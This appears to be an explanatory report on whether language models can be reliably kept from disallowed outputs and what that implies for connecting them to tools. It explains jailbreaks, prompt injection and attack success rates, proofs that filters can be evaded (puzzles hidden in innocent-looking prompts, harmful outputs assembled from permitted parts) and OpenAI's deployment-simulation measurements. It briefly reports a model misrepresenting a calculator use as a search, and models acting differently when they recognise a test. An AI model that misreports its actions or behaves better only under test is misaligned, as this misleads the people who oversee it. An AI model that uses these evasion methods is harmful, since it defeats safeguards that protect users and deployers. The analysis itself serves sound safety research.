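# Can large language models be reliably kept from disallowed outputs, and what follows for connecting them to important systems?

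## Disallowed outputs, safety training and what "reliably" means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs on very large collections of writing and offer them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents. An agent is a model connected to tools that turn its outputs into actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or placing an order. Developers write policies on what their models must not produce, such as help with building weapons, and businesses that build products on these models usually add their own rules. A disallowed output is any text or action that these policies or rules forbid.

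Developers try to prevent disallowed outputs through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and by adding filters and other safeguards. Testers keep obtaining the forbidden material. This raises the questions of whether anyone can control a language model's outputs well enough to rely on that control and, given the answer, what should depend on those outputs. Forbidden text on a screen has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may issue a forbidden command that takes effect at once. Engineers use the term "tight coupling" for connections that act this quickly and leave little room to correct errors.

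### From probabilities to text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. At any ordinary setting above zero, the same question can receive different answers.

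The model produces refusals in the same way. After a forbidden request, it might put 99.9% of the probability on tokens that begin a refusal and the rest on tokens that begin an answer. It then adds the sampled token to the text and continues from there.

Safety training changes these probabilities, and developers do it in several ways. One is imitation. The developer pairs requests with good answers, including refusals where the policy calls for them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of the good answer becomes more probable. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train refusals with a loss of this form (leaving out a modification of their own):

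L(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the harmful request, y is the desired refusal, and the loss falls as each token of the refusal becomes more probable. They used 5,000 harmful requests for this term. They added a second term to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour on 4,700 harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything.

Another method is reinforcement learning from feedback. The model writes answers, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Some developers also train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model family released in July 2026, credits such reasoning with helping the company's models follow its guidelines and resist attempts to bypass them. The policy's wording can then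 shape the answer more directly than training examples do. But the reasoning is itself sampled text, so there is still some chance that it reaches the wrong conclusion.

None of these methods installs a rule against disallowed outputs. The last step of the usual calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so training can make the opening of a bad answer very unlikely without removing it. Operators often discard the least likely tokens at each step, but this removes some improbable continuations whether or not they are forbidden. Coalson and Hong contrast refusal in language models with traditional engineering, where designers build a safety mechanism explicitly and know how it fails. Refusal emerges from a training objective that doesn't dictate its internal structure. In the four models on which they tested this, refusal could depend on a single internal feature with no working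 back-up.

Rules in ordinary software have a weakness too. A line of code that deletes every message containing a certain word will do so every time, but it will miss the same word misspelt. Policies on disallowed output concern meaning, which nobody knows how to capture in a line of code, so developers use training instead.

### Unprompted failures, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a supermarket's policy forbids its recipe assistant from naming rival shops. A customer asks where to find saffron, and the assistant recommends a competitor. This is an unprompted failure, because nobody was trying to cause it.

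Another customer has heard about the ban and, for fun, rewords his question until the assistant names the competitor. The wording that works is a jailbreak, an input that gets a user output the safeguards were meant to prevent.

A third customer asks the assistant to summarise a recipe from a website. The site's owner has placed a line in the page telling AI assistants to recommend his own shop, and the summary duly ends with the recommendation. Neither the customer nor the supermarket wanted it. This is prompt injection: a third party puts instructions into material that the model reads and so diverts it from the instructions of its user or deployer. It works because models do not dependably separate text they should obey from text they should merely process. (OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user is the one trying to override the deployer's instructions. Under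 the definitions used here that is a jailbreak.)

The available remedies depend on who causes the failure. Account bans can deter a jailbreaker, but they are useless against instructions on a stranger's web page, because the account holder is then the victim.

### What counts as reliable

People who call a model's behaviour reliable may mean that it has a low average failure rate, that it resists a determined attacker, or that it is guaranteed never to produce a disallowed output.

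A model can have a low average rate of disallowed outputs and still be easy to attack. Let p(x) be the probability that input x leads to a disallowed output. The average rate weights each p(x) by how often users send x, while an attacker looks for the x with the highest p(x) and sends that one. An input that no ordinary user would type adds nothing to the average, even if it produces a disallowed output every time.

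OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produces harassment in ordinary conversations, by OpenAI's estimate, but its safeguards can still be defeated by deliberate attack. Before release, OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model generate a new final reply for each, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then attacked the safeguards around the same model. According to OpenAI, every round of AISI's testing found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The two results concern different subjects, and AISI's testers could see the exact policy wording and the filters' decisions in real time, which a criminal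 could not. Even so, nobody could have predicted AISI's findings from the harassment estimate, because ordinary conversations contain almost none of the inputs that a skilled attacker builds. OpenAI thinks it "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist for any model".

A guarantee is much stronger than a good test result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, failed in all 129 test scenarios. Attackers choose what to send, so those scenarios are not a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet. Even if they were, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding up to about 2.3% of the time. To guarantee anything, a developer needs an argument that covers every input in some stated class, or a barrier that works regardless of what the model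 produces.

### Attack success rates

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that yield the disallowed output, but this definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that most published figures are shares of targeted requests, and that researchers differ on how many tries each request gets. They criticize a 2023 comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from generating 392 responses to each request and judging the most promising one, while the lower score came from a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not establish which method was better.

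An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack against three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. A success rate is close to meaningless without its denominator, the number of tries and the judging method, and many headlines leave these out.

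### How small rates accumulate

If a single attempt produces a disallowed output with probability p, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disallowed output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% over 10,000. To keep that chance below 1% over a million attempts, p must be no more than about one in 100 million.

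Nguyen and colleagues found something similar without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature, their language-model judge counted at least one response as a success for half the requests, and an informal manual check gave a figure near 42%. They hypothesize that safety training may give "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". Their results from three small models cannot settle whether this is true of larger ones, but the hypothesis fits how the training works.

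Real attempts are often not independent, though, and the formula's result can then be too high or too low. The security firm Gray Swan measures how often prompt injections succeed within a given number of attempts. The table compares some of its results, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), with what the formula gives from the single-attempt rate.

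| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Success measured | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | about 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | about 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | about 3% |

The measured rates climb steeply but still fall short of the formula, probably because targets differ in difficulty. As an extreme example, suppose one request in a hundred produces a disallowed output 10% of the time and the other 99 never do. The average rate is 0.001. Someone who repeats a single request 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed if it is the weak one and will never succeed otherwise, so only 1% of requests ever break. But 1,000 requests drawn at random from the same mixture will include at least one failure with the 63% probability that the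 formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates these two situations and derives a different scaling law for repeated attempts on one target.

The random stream better describes a service with many users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query i its own probability pᵢ of producing a disallowed output. The risk of at least one such output is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and they find that a few queries often account for most of it. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a test can easily miss those few. Still, by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a sample of 900, they predicted the risk at 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. They assumed an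 attacker who does not adapt.

If the attacker adapts, the attempts are also not independent, but in this case the formula understates the danger. He learns from each refusal, so his fiftieth attempt is better than his first, and once he has a universal jailbreak, his later requests almost always succeed. The defender can also interrupt the sequence by closing the account or patching the weakness before attempt 1,000.

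### The layers of a deployed system

That interruption is one reason developers do not rely on the trained model alone. They supplement its refusals with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that inspect requests, outputs or the main model's internal activity and can block a response. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations, which can lead to restrictions or a ban, and use access programmes to reserve the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. For agents, they add tool permissions, which limit what the model can access, and confirmation steps, which require a person to approve risky actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on the company's preparations for its September 2026 flagship, describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection.

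How much the layers add again depends on whether they fail independently. Two layers that each let through one attack in a hundred will together let through one in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but still one in a hundred if the same attacks fool both. This is why OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers. Tool permissions differ from the other layers because they do not depend on anyone recognising a bad output. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever text it produces.

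## What mathematical results say about prevention

Testing cannot guarantee how a model will behave on every input, so researchers have turned to proofs. Most of the published theorems show that, under stated assumptions, no training method or filter of a certain kind prevents every disallowed output. How far these results apply to real products depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

### Every text has some probability

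Ordinary sampling gives every token a positive probability at each step. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Every finite text, including every disallowed one, is therefore a possible response to every prompt.

Truncated sampling, in which the operator discards the least likely tokens at each step, makes many texts impossible to generate. But if a prompt makes a disallowed continuation likely, truncation keeps it.

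A more serious weakness is that a positive probability may be negligible. The risk depends on the total probability of all disallowed responses to a prompt. If that total were 10⁻³⁰, a billion requests a day for a billion years would give less than one chance in a billion of ever producing one. The probability of one particular text is a poor guide to the risk, because models routinely produce texts that were individually very unlikely. An ordinary 100-token answer whose tokens each had a 50% chance also has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The argument sets no lower limit on the total, so it is compatible with a model that never produces a disallowed response in practice.

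### How a prompt can raise a small probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which the right prompt turns a tiny probability into a large one. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = a · P₋ + (1 − a) · P₊

Here P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is a component that behaves well, and a is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad component against the good one to

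[a / (1 − a)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Sentences more typical of the bad component than of the good one therefore raise the odds of the bad component. Suppose each such sentence adds β nats of evidence on average, where one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. After n sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of roughly e^(βn). If they started at about a, they become even when n is about ln(1/a)/β.

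If β = 1 and a = 10⁻⁶, the attacker needs about 14 sentences to reach even odds and about 18 to reach odds of 99 to 1. If better training cuts a to 10⁻⁹, a thousandfold improvement, the attacker needs only about 7 more sentences. For even odds to require 1,000 sentences, training would have to reduce a to about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

The theorem uses a behaviour score that runs from −1 to +1 for each sentence. If the bad component's expected score never rises above some negative number γ, then for any small ε there is a prompt of (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, the prompt is about 20 sentences long. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model produces.

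Wolf and colleagues extend this to some common defences. Fixed safety instructions at the start of the input lengthen the prompt an attacker needs in proportion to the instructions' length. In a conversation, the model's early refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text to outweigh them. Generating many responses and keeping only the best-behaved one helps little. With 100 responses, the attacker needs fewer than five extra sentences if each contributes one nat of evidence. Truncated sampling doesn't block the attack either, because after the attacker's prompt the bad continuation is the probable one.

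Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so assuming a mixture rules out no models. The theorem's more demanding assumptions are that the bad component keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, and that its sentences keep providing evidence to distinguish it from the other component, however long the prompt becomes. If training teaches a model to recover in the middle of a bad text, or if the two components come to predict the same sentences, the odds in favor of the bad component stop rising and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed parameters and no classifier around it.

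There is some evidence that the mechanism occurs. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat version to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Their fitted values predicted that the original model's behaviour would turn after about three sentences, and it did turn at a similar length. They also found that β was about five times smaller in the model before safety training, which led them to conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Their tests used a 2023 model family and traits such as agreeableness, so it is unclear whether the conditions hold for a current model asked for dangerous help.

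### Filters with less computing power than the model

If the model alone can't provide the guarantee, adding a filter may not provide it either. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that no filter of certain kinds works for every model.

Their theorem on prompt filters uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computing time. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, after each squaring keeping only the remainder on division by n, a product of two primes. Cryptographers believe that, for large n, nobody can speed this up without knowing the primes, even with many computers working in parallel. In a small example with n = 7 × 11 = 77 and r = 2, ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024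 and leave a remainder of 16. Someone who knows the primes can replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of a prompt that looks innocent. This is possible because people can word innocent requests in many ways. The model recovers the puzzle, spends the time needed to solve it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs for much less time cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let the harmful prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

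The gap in computing power is essential, since a filter with as much time as the model could open the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues think the gap is realistic because an operator with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model. They also prove versions in which no efficient filter works, even one more powerful than the model. But those versions in effect assume a model set up to help the attacker, since it either shares a secret key with him or has a public key he can use.

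For output filters, Ball and colleagues let the filter run for longer than the model, but they rely on an unusual definition of harm. For any model M, they construct both a measure of harm and a model M′ with a similar running time. The outputs of M′ are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. This works because the outputs of M′ contain locked messages that would take far too long to open. The measure depends on the contents of those messages, so neither the filter nor the model can evaluate it.

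Some real harms may be like this. Nobody can easily foresee every consequence of a complex business plan, which is roughly the example Ball and colleagues give. But many policies on disallowed output concern things a trained reader can recognise, such as harassment. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine.

Both theorems show that filters fail for some models. They don't show that any commercial model unpacks hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorems do rule out a filter that is safe for every model, so anyone who guarantees a filter must also prove something about the model. Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing contrived cases, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw once regarded as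 a theoretical edge case. The theft is a good reason to look for hidden channels in real models, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The theorems assume a filter that can't inspect the model's internal activity, so they don't cover classifiers that can.

### A measured plateau

In a July 2026 preprint, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay combine the sampling argument with limits on filters, then look for the effect in real models. They call training "support-preserving" if every response that was possible before it remains possible afterwards, which excludes truncation to zero. They then claim that every filter that may query the model at most q times per prompt leaves the rate of harmful responses above some positive floor.

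The proofs are only sketches, and the claim is false for a filter that is free to refuse. Such a filter can return the same refusal every time without querying the model, so its rate of harmful outputs is zero. The claim does hold if the filter must pass on one of the q responses it has sampled, since all of them might be harmful. But the minimum rate can then be extremely low. If each response independently has a 10% chance of being harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly, 64 samples bring the rate down to 10⁻⁶⁴.

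One of their supporting theorems assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It shows that, for a specially constructed family of models, any efficient filter must differ from an ideal one by at least a certain amount. The ideal filter would remove harmful responses and leave the rest unchanged. The theorem doesn't set a minimum amount of harm, because a filter that always refuses would let no harmful responses through but would also be far from the ideal.

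Dutt and colleagues sent adversarial prompts to several models, used a filter to select the least risky of up to q responses, and measured the share of selected responses that were harmful.

| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The rates fall and then nearly level off, which Dutt and colleagues interpret as a floor. A more elaborate filter with pattern detection and a self-critique step also stayed above zero. But if every prompt to the largest model had the same 24% chance of a harmful response and the filter could recognise harm, sixteen samples would reduce the rate to about one in eight billion. The measured 12% must therefore come from prompts that nearly always draw a response labelled harmful, or from a filter that can't find the good responses.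 Both are plausible, because the filter ranked responses by a keyword score and a keyword rule also decided which ones counted as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges showed how badly keyword rules can mislabel responses, and drawing more samples does not stop a harmless answer from being counted as harmful. The plateau is real for this crude filter, but it is weak evidence about classifiers that developers train for the task.

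### Policies that no program can apply exactly

More computing power would make it possible to solve the puzzle in the prompt-filter theorem, but it wouldn't help with some policies. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. Rice's theorem (1953) states that every non-trivial question about what a program computes is undecidable. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this theorem to language models that write code. If a policy forbids code based on what it would do when run, no filter can judge all code correctly.

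*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce every finite text. It proves that a filter can block all of the model's forbidden outputs and let all others through if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given text is forbidden. If such a filter existed, a program could classify any text by searching for a prompt and a random seed that make the model produce it, then checking whether the filter blocks it. For an undecidable policy, a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

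Real products limit output length, which removes the strict impossibility. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so a complete table of verdicts exists in principle. The table would be too large to write down, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Both Glukhov and colleagues and Amer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The results still show that no general method can produce correct filters for such policies at every length, though a particular product may have a correct filter.

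Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem, about encoded text, that does hold for outputs of limited length. Suppose that a model can apply any reversible encoding a user requests, and that a policy forbids an encoded version of a forbidden text whenever the recipient can decode it. A filter that inspects only the output cannot determine which encoding the user requested. Any innocent-looking text could be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

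The result is weaker than it first appears. If a private code pairs the word "yes" with a forbidden document, the user must already have the document and learns nothing from the model. A user who wants new information needs a general encoding, and its output will usually look like gibberish, which a filter can block. A filter that also reads the request may detect the instruction to encode, and Glukhov and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't cover such filters.

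### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Suppose a company's assistant is allowed to state the total pay of any team but never the pay of one person. A user asks for the total for Ann's team, and later for the total for the same team without Ann. Both answers comply with the policy, and the difference between them is Ann's pay.

Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompts" for attacks that assemble a disallowed output from permitted parts. Their main example is ransomware, malicious software whose functions can each be ordinary. If a user requests the functions in separate conversations, a filter that examines one conversation at a time has nothing to block. Making the filter more accurate won't help, because it already judged each conversation correctly. The operator has to monitor what an account collects over time or forbid some of the functions, which also denies them to honest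 users.

Glukhov and colleagues show that even a model limited to two permitted outputs can convey any text, one bit per request, if the model complies with the requests and nobody filters them. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 requests, which an operator monitoring accounts would almost certainly notice.

Decomposition also requires the user to know how the parts fit together, which may be the hard part. For example, a model that can output every letter of the alphabet has not revealed every secret that can be written with those letters. This requirement offers less protection when the model is an agent. Glukhov and colleagues point out that when a model's outputs are instructions to a tool, the tool may combine harmless-looking pieces into a forbidden action even if no user understands the plan.

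### What the proofs leave possible

A program that returns the same refusal to every request never produces a disallowed output, so no valid theorem can show that safety alone is impossible. The negative results all concern safety together with usefulness, usually with usefulness as an assumption. Ball and colleagues require a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. Wolf and colleagues assume that *a* is above zero, which rules out a model that only refuses. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) also considers both, and proves, under smoothness assumptions, that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet separate requirements for harmful and benign inputs.

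None of these theorems establishes how many requests a system must refuse to be safe. Even "infinitely many" blocked texts might all be texts that nobody would ever want. Amer and colleagues show that worst-case and average error rates can differ greatly. For any fixed distribution of outputs, a finite list of texts can cover all but a tiny fraction δ of it. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on that list lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks a permitted output with a probability below δ. This works even for an undecidable policy. No general procedure can build such filters, because someone must first classify the listed texts correctly, but their existence shows that undecidability sets no minimum on the average error rate.

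A low average error offers little protection if an attacker chooses the inputs. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the expected loss per use by multiplying the probability that the user is an attacker, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the smallest loss that a success causes. If one use in a million is an attack, half the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $100 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. This bound doesn't depend on the filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic. The success probability has to come from experiments because none of the theorems provides it.

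Exact enforcement is possible when the permitted outputs are few enough to check. Glukhov and colleagues propose restricting outputs to a short list of approved templates, which people can examine one by one before the system is deployed. An encrypted message will almost never match a template, so encoding attacks become much less effective. The model may still choose the wrong template, and it can no longer write freely, which is what most people want a language model for.

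Exact control over actions is also possible. No filter can determine from the text of every program whether it will perform a forbidden action, but Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor enforces a list of forbidden actions without error if it observes each attempted action and can stop it. Tool permissions work on the same principle. They don't prevent harm that lies in the content of a permitted action, such as a fraudulent email sent by an agent that is allowed to send email.

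Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a positive result for free text that requires no definition of harm. Their method uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, though the operator doesn't need to know which. It draws a response from one model at random and computes its probability under every model. It then accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values. With two models and s = 1, a response with a probability of 0.02 under one model and 0.0001 under the other has only about a 1% chance of acceptance. After R rejections, the method abstains.

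The probability of a harmful output is then at most R times the average for the s safest models. If each of those models has a 10⁻⁹ probability of producing one and R is 100, the limit is 10⁻⁷. The drawback is that the method sometimes abstains, and it does so more often when the models' responses overlap less. With R = 100, it abstains less than 1% of the time if each round has a 5% chance of producing an accepted response, but about 90% of the time if that chance is 0.1%. Kalai and colleagues report that the responses of even harmless language models may overlap very little. They also expect the method to help less against jailbreaks than against flaws planted in a minority of the models, because a single jailbreak often works on many models. On such a prompt, even the safest models are likely to produce harmful outputs, so the limit is too high to offer protection.

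## How often disallowed output occurs when nobody is attacking

The theorems don't give the rate at which a real model produces disallowed outputs, so developers have to measure it. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI estimates the rate for ordinary use by replaying past conversations through it, and it publishes these estimates.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, using a method it calls deployment simulation. It took text conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from ChatGPT users who had allowed their conversations to be used to improve its models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new final replies, and an automatic grader labelled them under OpenAI's content policies. The share of replies that break a policy is the forecast for ordinary use after release.

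OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through the same simulation for comparison. The rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% with the old model to 0.07% with the new one, and the rate of disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, but OpenAI's threshold was lenient enough that about one in ten unchanged categories would cross it by chance, so either change may be noise.

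Such rates still add up to many violations because deployed models handle billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues. At one billion turns a day, the GPT-5.6 Sol rates would mean about 86,000 harassment violations and 700,000 pieces of disallowed sexual content. Fewer would reach users, because the forecasts cover the model's outputs before classifiers and other system-level safeguards act. The counts also aren't weighted by severity, so a cruel joke counts the same as a sustained threat.

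At rates this low, even rare grading errors can change the estimate substantially. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, those errors would account for 5 of the 8.6 violations. Missed violations would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

To check the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the resulting rates with those it had measured in real use. The two sets of rates differed by a median factor of 1.2. This check captures errors in the replay but not changes in what people ask once a new model is available.

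Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method more strictly. They fixed their forecasts for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, in 20 categories before looking at its measured rates, and made retrospective forecasts for two other releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers may be able to remove.

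They also compared the simulation's GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the preceding model. The simulation was no more accurate overall, but it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

Models also rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, which would make the measured rate of disallowed output too low. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It said that at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests were tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

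Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough independent check.

### Why challenging prompts give much higher rates

OpenAI's safety reports also contain failure rates hundreds of times higher than these. The higher rates come from a benchmark of "challenging prompts", which OpenAI built from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on this benchmark with the simulation's forecasts and the rates that Williams and colleagues later measured in real conversations.

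| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Measured per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The harassment rate on challenging prompts is about 330 times the rate in real conversations. To estimate the real rate from the challenging-prompt rate, OpenAI would have to know how often users send such prompts and how often the model fails on everything else. If one turn in 1,000 were as hard as the benchmark and the model never failed on the rest, a 21.0% harassment rate on challenging prompts would mean 21 violations per 100,000 turns.

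Prompts of this kind are more common in some categories than in others, so the benchmark doesn't correctly rank the categories by how often disallowed output occurs in real use. GPT-5.4 failed the benchmark more often on violence than on sexual content, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content. It had no benchmark failures on extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, although disallowed output in both categories occurred in real conversations. A benchmark made from old models' mistakes will also miss mistakes that only the new model makes.

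The scores are also a poor guide to changes in real rates. Across three releases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The benchmark predicted the direction correctly in 7 and the simulation in 12. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the safety report, describes a related test that simulated long conversations with difficult users. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol broke the self-harm policy in 9.9% of replies, against 3.3% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. But OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new version with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

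Challenging prompts show whether a developer is fixing known weaknesses. On this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra performed at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card's section on model safety doesn't forecast how often disallowed content occurs in ordinary conversations, so nobody can convert Astra's scores into that rate. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but those flags concern an agent's actions during its work and don't provide a rate for chat.

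Comparisons between simulations also need care. GPT-5.4's measured harassment rate was more than seven times the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI made large changes to its simulation between these models, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the changes to the simulation.

### What a clean test can establish

For the most dangerous outputs, a developer would like to test a model many times and find no failures. If n independent trials all pass, the highest failure probability p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

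(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n, when p is small. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. A model that fails once in a million turns would still produce about 1,000 disallowed outputs a day on a service with a billion daily turns.

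The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the tester needs twice as many trials to support the same bound. A new version of the model needs a new test, unless there is good reason to think it fails as rarely as the old one.

OpenAI runs large simulations, but says they can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

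Failures that nobody has thought of are even harder to measure, because no grader checks for them. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the result rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. For a failure that the grader always recognises, the 3/n bound from the same number of replies would be nearly seven times lower.

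Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, made the general case against relying on tests for very high reliability in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their argument is easy to restate for separate trials. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

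(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

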